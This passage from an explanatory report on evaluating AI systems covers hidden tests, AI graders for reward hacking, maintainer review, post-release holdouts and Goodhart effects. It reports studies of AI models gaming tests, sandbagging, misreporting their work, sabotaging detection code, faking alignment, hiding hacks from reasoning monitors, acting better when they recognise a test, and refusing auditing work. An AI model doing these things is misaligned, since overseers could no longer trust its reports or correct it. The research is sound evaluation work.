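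The table gives the results for five of the models, because the sixth became unavailable before Quan and colleagues could finish testing it. AUROC is another name for the C statistic, here the probability that a case of cheating gets a higher suspicion score than an honest response.

| Grader | AUROC | Correct verdicts | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
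| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

The differences in the last column matter when most responses are honest. Among 9,900 honest responses, Gemini's rate would produce 218 false alarms and GPT-5 Nano's would produce 3,495.

The four strongest graders in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long agent records than on the others, and the share of cheating they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. A company that used agents for real work would need to monitor records like these. The length of the records may not be the only reason for the drop, because the two datasets also differ from the others in the kinds of cheating they contain and how they were labeled.

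Accuracy also varied by the type of cheating. The same four graders were right in 98% to 100% of cases involving changes to the code that computes the reward. They were right in only 54% to 72% of cases where an agent interfered with its surroundings, for example by changing a time limit so that a test would pass. The second range is uncertain because it comes from at most 43 examples.

Training a grader on labeled examples did not reliably solve these problems. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised its AUROC on the held-out source in five of the six cases, by as much as 0.24, but lowered it by 0.14 in the other. When they trained the model on open-ended responses, it scored 0.997 on new responses of that kind but only 0.445 on multiple-choice ones. A developer who tested the grader only on material like its training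 data would have greatly overestimated how well it worked elsewhere.

### How many flags are real

In autumn 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in records of agents' work. The report was based on Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which used a dataset from METR (2025), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. People had reviewed the records in that dataset and labeled the misbehavior.

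METR found that its best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of misbehavior when they wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability.

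Sandbagging is harder to detect than reward hacking because it may leave no trace in the agent's work, while reward hacking usually leaves one. Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 model had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. METR found that access to the agent's written reasoning greatly helped auditors detect sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. The dataset contained few natural examples of misbehavior, and these were not very diverse, so the results may not hold for subtler cases.

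Even a grader that catches nearly all reward hacking can produce mostly false alarms, because honest runs are far more common. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain reward hacking, and the grader flags 98% of those runs and 3% of the honest ones. It then flags 98 runs with reward hacking and 297 honest runs, so only about 25% of its flags are correct.

The share depends heavily on how common reward hacking is. The next table uses the same grader.

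| Runs with reward hacking, out of 10,000 | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | 270 | 78% |
| 200 | 196 | 294 | 40% |
| 100 | 98 | 297 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 300 | 3% |

OpenTools also gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, the same ratio as in the second row. A rate of 2% is plausible for current agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of them, and of agents evading monitoring in about the same share.

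False alarms take up reviewers' time. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each flag, the 395 flags in the example would take about 99 hours, or one hour for each real case. Checking all 10,000 runs would take 2,500 hours, so the grader still saves most of that time.

The evaluator can also send the flagged runs to a second grader. If the second grader had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm 96 of the 98 real cases and only about nine of the 297 false alarms, so 91% of the remaining flags would be real. But their mistakes may be related, because the same legitimate code can look suspicious to both. If the second grader confirmed half of the false alarms, only 39% of the remaining flags would be real.

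Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable when a company has to catch almost every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. An evaluator can make that estimate with the formula

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, 3.95% of runs are flagged, so the true rate is (3.95 − 3) ÷ (98 − 3), or 1%. The estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is 3.5% but the evaluator believes it is 3%, the formula gives 1.5% instead of 1%. The evaluator should therefore have people check a random sample of the runs, including some without flags, to measure the grader's errors on the material being graded.

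Using AI to read long records can be expensive. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. It warned that one of the models it used often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Hall and Thompson also tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the records.

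### Expert review

Experts can judge whether work is good enough to use, which is closer to the intended outcome than whether it passes tests or contains cheating. In software projects, a *maintainer* reviews each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main version. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review changes written by AI models for the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

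The changes were solutions to 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults. Five models wrote them, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these solutions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR asked the maintainers to apply their usual standards, except that the AI did not have to supply new tests.

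Experts disagree with each other, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the acceptance rate for AI solutions by that figure. If 57% of a model's solutions pass the tests and maintainers accept 22%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 22/68, or 32%, and the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate shrinks from 35 points to 25.

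On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human-written solutions, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. In the example above, the gap would then be between 17 and 30 points, which is still substantial. METR's published margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

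Some of the solutions that maintainers rejected had passed the tests without fixing the fault, and some had fixed it but broken other code. The test score therefore overstated how well the software worked. Other rejected solutions worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, which would make the software harder to maintain. Code quality is an untargeted secondary outcome when developers reward a model only for passing tests, but the model might have written equally poor code before that training.

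Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher pass rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more solutions that passed the tests without fixing the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. A single acceptance rate would not show these differences, so an evaluator should ask reviewers to record the reasons for each decision.

The tests seemed to reject few good solutions. METR had the maintainers review some solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid solution for only one problem. This supports METR's decision to assume that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests.

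METR also tested whether maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores. It improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing.

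Each model had only one attempt, while human programmers can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The changes in this study were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed work on 18 larger problems, whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

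Models have also improved since the study. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's newer tests of public models. The 24-point gap is not a reliable estimate for models released in late 2026, though the same method could measure the gap for them.

Expert review is slow and hard to expand. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly, and still covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. A developer could use hidden tests and graders on every task and have experts review a random sample. If experts saw only flagged work, they would never find the problems that the automatic methods missed.

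### Behavior on unrelated tasks

Reward hacking in training can also affect how a model behaves on tasks where it has nothing to gain. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents or instructions describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks known to be vulnerable to those methods and rewarded it for passing the tests.

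The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse on evaluations that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Preventing the model from cheating during training also prevented the wider misconduct, which is good evidence that learning to cheat caused it.

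Two further results limit how much an evaluator can conclude from good behavior. After Anthropic gave the model standard safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent, so an evaluator who tested only conversations would have missed the problem. In another experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A model can therefore exploit its tests constantly and behave fairly well elsewhere.

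The effect may also differ in size in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that made it easy. They have since found further evidence of the pattern. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

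Outside organizations can test AI systems on new tasks without access to the training process. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports one such test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each version five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

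These rates can be used to compare models, but they don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use. Finding what caused the difference between models would require comparison training runs. The rates can also be too low if a model recognizes the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that telling Claude Fable 5.2 about a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7%.

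The table compares the four indicators.

| Indicator | Kinds of gaming it reveals | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Memorized answers, programs fitted to the visible tests, and features that fail when combined | Shortcuts that work on every input the tests cover | Writing tests that cover realistic use |
| Independent graders | Hard-coded answers, altered tests, shortcuts visible in the code, and some sandbagging | Subtle cheating in long records, and kinds of cheating the grader has not learned to recognize | Computing and checking false alarms |
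| Expert review | Changes that do not fix the fault, damage to other features, and neglect of code quality | Faults that reviewers overlook, and problems in work they do not sample | Experts' time |
| Behavior on unrelated tasks | Cheating habits that carry over to new tasks, including deception and sabotage | Gaming confined to the trained task | Building varied scenarios and training comparison models |

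## Measuring downstream effects after an AI system is deployed

Hidden tests, graders and expert reviewers can examine an AI system before release, but some harms appear only when people use it. Flattery that pleases someone in one conversation may mislead them over a month of daily use. Faster coding may achieve little if nobody has time to review the code. A harm can also be too rare for a small trial to detect. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, while ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include about 560,000.

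To find these harms, an evaluator has to trace the system's effects from the target measure to the result people wanted. For a chatbot, these effects might be a click of approval, then a return visit the next day, then a good decision based on the chatbot's advice. The later effects take longer to measure and have more causes besides the chatbot, but they are closer to the intended outcome.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

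In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During training, several reward signals scored the model's answers, and high-scoring answers became more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how memory and recent data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably contributed, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

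Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial that compares two versions on different users) seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI put the users' positive response ahead of the testers' doubts. It completed the release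 on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

The A/B test was a weak check because it measured user approval, which was already part of the training reward. A longer test of approval and return visits might not have helped, since flattery can bring people back.

A direct measure of sycophancy would have been a better held-out indicator. OpenAI could have asked the old and new models to rate 200 business plans twice, presenting each plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the old model had rated plans 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale when they were presented as the user's, and the new model had rated them 1.5 points higher, flattery would have increased, even if users enjoyed it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed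 one in 2022.

Such a test would probably have exposed the problem, but it could have stopped the release only if OpenAI had agreed to act on the result. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress rather than to block releases. Afterward, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early.

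These changes suit problems that testers can see in a few conversations. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the late-March version the company restored was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell from these cases how many crises a less sycophantic model would have prevented.

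OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Distressed people may use a chatbot more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use caused harm. Still, the result makes frequent use a poor sign that people are benefiting.

### Engagement and what users say they want

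Social media companies faced a similar problem earlier because they rank posts by how likely users are to engage with them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's ranking from outside the company. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

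The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. The target measure therefore rose, while users' stated satisfaction rose only slightly on average and fell for political tweets. The average alone would not have shown that fall, so an evaluator should look separately at the kinds of content where harm seems most likely.

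Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility compared with Twitter's algorithm, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A ranking based on stated preferences would therefore need its own checks, although a pool of more than 20 tweets might have included more civil ones from the other side.

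The audit measured immediate reactions at one point in time, among users who were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Its results may not imply lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

### From code written to software used

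Software work has a longer chain of measurable steps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' activity changed. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone.

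| Outcome | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. In app stores, the number of new apps rose without a matching rise in use. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level. Downloads of new Android apps also held steady, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell.

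A small downstream gain can result from proxy gaming or from a *bottleneck*, a slower step that limits the whole process. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If AI doubles the team's output to 20 equally good changes, the number released rises by only 20%, from 10 to 12.

Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. With their fitted values, if one stage's output grows by a factor of A, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

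(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts a 54% increase in files changed, close to the measured 51%. Even with unlimited code, the predicted increase would be only 59%. Applying the formula at each later stage gives a 9% increase in releases, against a measured 10%. The model therefore reproduces the shrinking gains without assuming any gaming. But the researchers chose its two parameters to fit these results, and code that was not worth releasing could produce the same pattern.

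A bottleneck should leave a growing queue of useful work that has not got through, while gaming should leave work of little value. To tell them apart, an evaluator can measure how long changes wait and have experts judge a random sample of them. In the app store data, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, which could mean that the additional apps were worse or that users had not found them yet.

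He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, looked more directly for gaming by following 802 developers at a software company with an explicit target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of code changes they merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

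Developers could have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. Output also rose mainly after each developer began using AI, not when the company announced the target. New features and bug fixes grew faster than changes overall, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Together, these results are good evidence against simple gaming. The growth in the size of changes is the weakest evidence, because AI tools often write more code than a task needs.

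The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that many faults do not lead to a reversal and that a rapid increase in new changes can lower the share of reversals. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle, which suggests that review became a bottleneck, which the company relieved by relying on automatic review. He and colleagues conclude that their checks are evidence against gaming but do not show how much the additional code was worth.

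### A check that supported the gain

In one trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening, the downstream outcome was favorable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them find cancers.

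| Outcome | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support raised the cancer detection rate without causing more false alarms. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never make the patient ill. Finding more of these cancers raises the detection rate and exposes women to treatment they don't need.

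Counting *interval cancers* helps guard against this mistake. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her last screening. Their number should fall if AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, but not if it only finds harmless ones.

The published rates, combined with the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, the detection rate would still have risen to 78.4% (338 out of 431). Most of the improvement in the target measure could therefore have occurred without any benefit to patients.

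Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the analysis, the researchers had set a limit of 20% more, so the result met their standard for being no worse than ordinary screening. It doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, and some of the additional cancers found with AI could still have been harmless. A real benefit is more likely, though, because the gain in detection came from invasive cancers and not from *in-situ* ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

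### Keeping some users on the old system

A company can run a similar comparison after release by keeping a random group of users, often called a *holdout*, on the old system. How long to keep the holdout depends on how quickly the effects develop. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. In several cases, the early effect was in the opposite direction to the long-term effect.

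| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

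Such reversals are rare. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision based on two weeks of data would have matched the decision based on two months 95% of the time. But the experts thought reversals were more likely when a company changed the quality of its content, which is also when engagement is likely to be a poor proxy. The evidence is also incomplete, because companies usually end experiments early when the results look very bad.

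*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models how a successful A/B test can precede a permanent loss of users. Suppose a service has 2,000 loyal users, of whom 95% stay each month, and 2,000 casual users, of whom 50% stay. Each month 100 loyal and 1,000 casual users join, so both numbers are stable. A new algorithm raises the share of casual users who stay to 55% but lowers the share of loyal users who stay to 93%. After one month, the service has gained 100 casual users and lost 40 loyal ones, an increase of 1.5%. The number of loyal users keeps falling, however, and in the seventh month the total drops below 4,000. It eventually settles at about 3,650, a loss of 9%.

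Experts say that some effects on a service's number of daily users take about a month to reach half their final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, only about 15% of the effect is visible after a week and 88% after three months. A short test can also raise a false alarm. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment in which page views dropped significantly in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third week.

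Before starting the test, the developer should choose the downstream outcomes, decide how long to follow them, and set a limit for each harm, as the mammography researchers did. If the confidence interval for a harm extends past its limit, the developer can continue the test but should not raise the limit. Detecting rare harms requires large groups. For example, detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% of users would take about 148,000 people in each group.

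The developer should also include people who stop using the product, since they may be the ones it harmed. If the developer keeps updating the new version during the test, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the updates, and the developer would need a separate test to find the cause of any harm.

Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old system, and some users miss real improvements. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that most long holdouts end without anyone learning anything from them. It recommends keeping one only for a clear purpose, such as measuring effects when users' responses are likely to change over time. A chatbot that people consult daily about personal problems would meet that condition, but a small change to its menu probably would not.

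## Keeping a held-out indicator from becoming a target

A held-out indicator, such as a holdout group or a set of hidden tests, is useful only while nothing optimizes for it. A developer may undermine it without meaning to, by rewarding the indicator or using it to choose which version of a system to keep. An AI system may also learn to recognize when someone is testing it. The indicator can then improve while the harm it was supposed to reveal stays the same or gets worse.

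### Rewarding the indicator

When an indicator reveals a problem, people are tempted to start rewarding good results on that indicator. Suppose the company that kept fifty shipping orders secret finds that its coding agent gets half of them wrong, and adds all fifty to the training reward. The agent might learn to compute shipping charges correctly, or it might learn fifty more special cases. It would get the fifty orders right either way, so the company could no longer use them to tell which had happened.

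This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues explain that early in AI training, answers that score well are usually better answers. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward unusual answers, and the score is a poor guide to their quality because the evaluator was built with few examples of them.

Google reported a clear case of this in October 2026. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and did not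 lead to a production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement, although the solutions contained more signs of cheating. Even someone who spotted every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have missed the increase in hacking. Suppose the model produced 1,000 reward hacks at the start and 1,260 in the same number of attempts at the end, in line with the second row. The number of hacks mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 888 to 801, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 112 to 459.

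Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests the penalty caused the fall. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Wong and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty during training, so checking that accuracy first offers little protection.

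### Choosing the version with the best hidden score

A developer can keep hidden tests out of training and still optimize for them by releasing whichever version scores highest. Suppose a developer trains several versions that would each pass 70% of realistic tasks, and their hidden scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score rises as the developer compares more versions, even though the versions are equally good.

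| Versions compared | Average score of the winner | True pass rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 70% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 70% |
| 100 | 77.5% | 70% |

The winner was just lucky, so its score on new tests would fall back to about 70%. The same regression to the mean helps penalized hospitals, because Medicare picks out the unlucky ones.

Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the best-scoring one usually brings some real improvement. If the true pass rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-scoring of 20 versions would on average score 76.7% and have a true pass rate of 72.1%. The choice gains about two points, but measured by the hidden score, the gain appears to be nearly seven. The developer would need a second set of tests, not used in the choice, to get a fair estimate.

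Selecting the version with the highest score on hidden tests can also favor gaming, even if nobody trained any version to beat those tests. Suppose 19 versions have a true pass rate of 70%. The twentieth has a true rate of 65% but uses a shortcut that the hidden tests miss, so its expected score is 80%. The best of the other 19 would typically score about 75.5%, so the developer would usually release the worst version.

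Repeated attempts to pass a release check have a similar effect. If a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits it ten times with trivial changes has a 65% chance of passing at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A limit of three attempts reduces that chance to 27%.

### Recognizing the test

An indicator can also fail because the system behaves differently when it is being checked. In November 2026, peralice tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

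| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about 40% less often than the older one without the line, and nearly 90% less often with it. An evaluator who used only obvious tests would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement. The 34% may be too low, since the model could have recognized some of the other runs as tests without being told.

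The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from one environment and one added line, which peralice chose because it had seemed most informative in earlier work. The line might also have made the model more careful by reminding it that cheating was unwelcome. If so, a similar reminder would help in ordinary use too.

Other observations by peralice suggest that Fable 5.2's good results on such tests do not fully carry over to other tasks. The model cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark of tempting environments, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with exploitable flaws that was not designed as a trap. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the grader had flagged, the model's descriptions of its work were so convincing that the flags looked like mistakes. A closer reading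 showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Evaluators should therefore check the work itself, not just the model's account of it.

Anthropic has checked whether its models recognize audits as tests. cheema (2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each audit transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

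As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognizing the test changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The size of the effect matters a lot. Suppose auditors find misconduct in 2% of transcripts. If recognition prevented all misconduct in the 43% of transcripts where the model recognized the test, and those situations would otherwise have been as tempting as the rest, the rate without recognition would be 2% ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5%. If recognition changed only harmless choices, the rate would still be 2%.

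### Models that follow the grader

A model can respond to a check even if its developer has never rewarded the result, as long as the model treats the check as something that might be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which can happen without the model considering the grader, as when it skips difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

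Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that pursues the intended outcome, because both do well when the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capabilities training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences.

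In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed the grader rewarded shifted the early version's rate of promise-breaking by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when both believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but more than twice as often when they believed that it rewarded finished work. An honesty test could therefore show steady improvement during training while the model became less trustworthy elsewhere.

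A second honesty evaluation, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set other authorities against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

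Training a model to cheat also increased the effect. For one style choice, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 points toward the grader's preference, while a copy that other researchers had trained to reward-hack shifted 86 points. A similarly trained copy of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

These results do not show how the released o3 behaves, because the study used versions without safety training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they could not rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favored one side. The 78-point gap is still strong evidence that a model's good behavior can depend on its beliefs about grading. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they recommend looking for reward-seeking throughout training, because good scores on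 a finished model can't rule it out.

### Deciding what to do when an indicator shows harm

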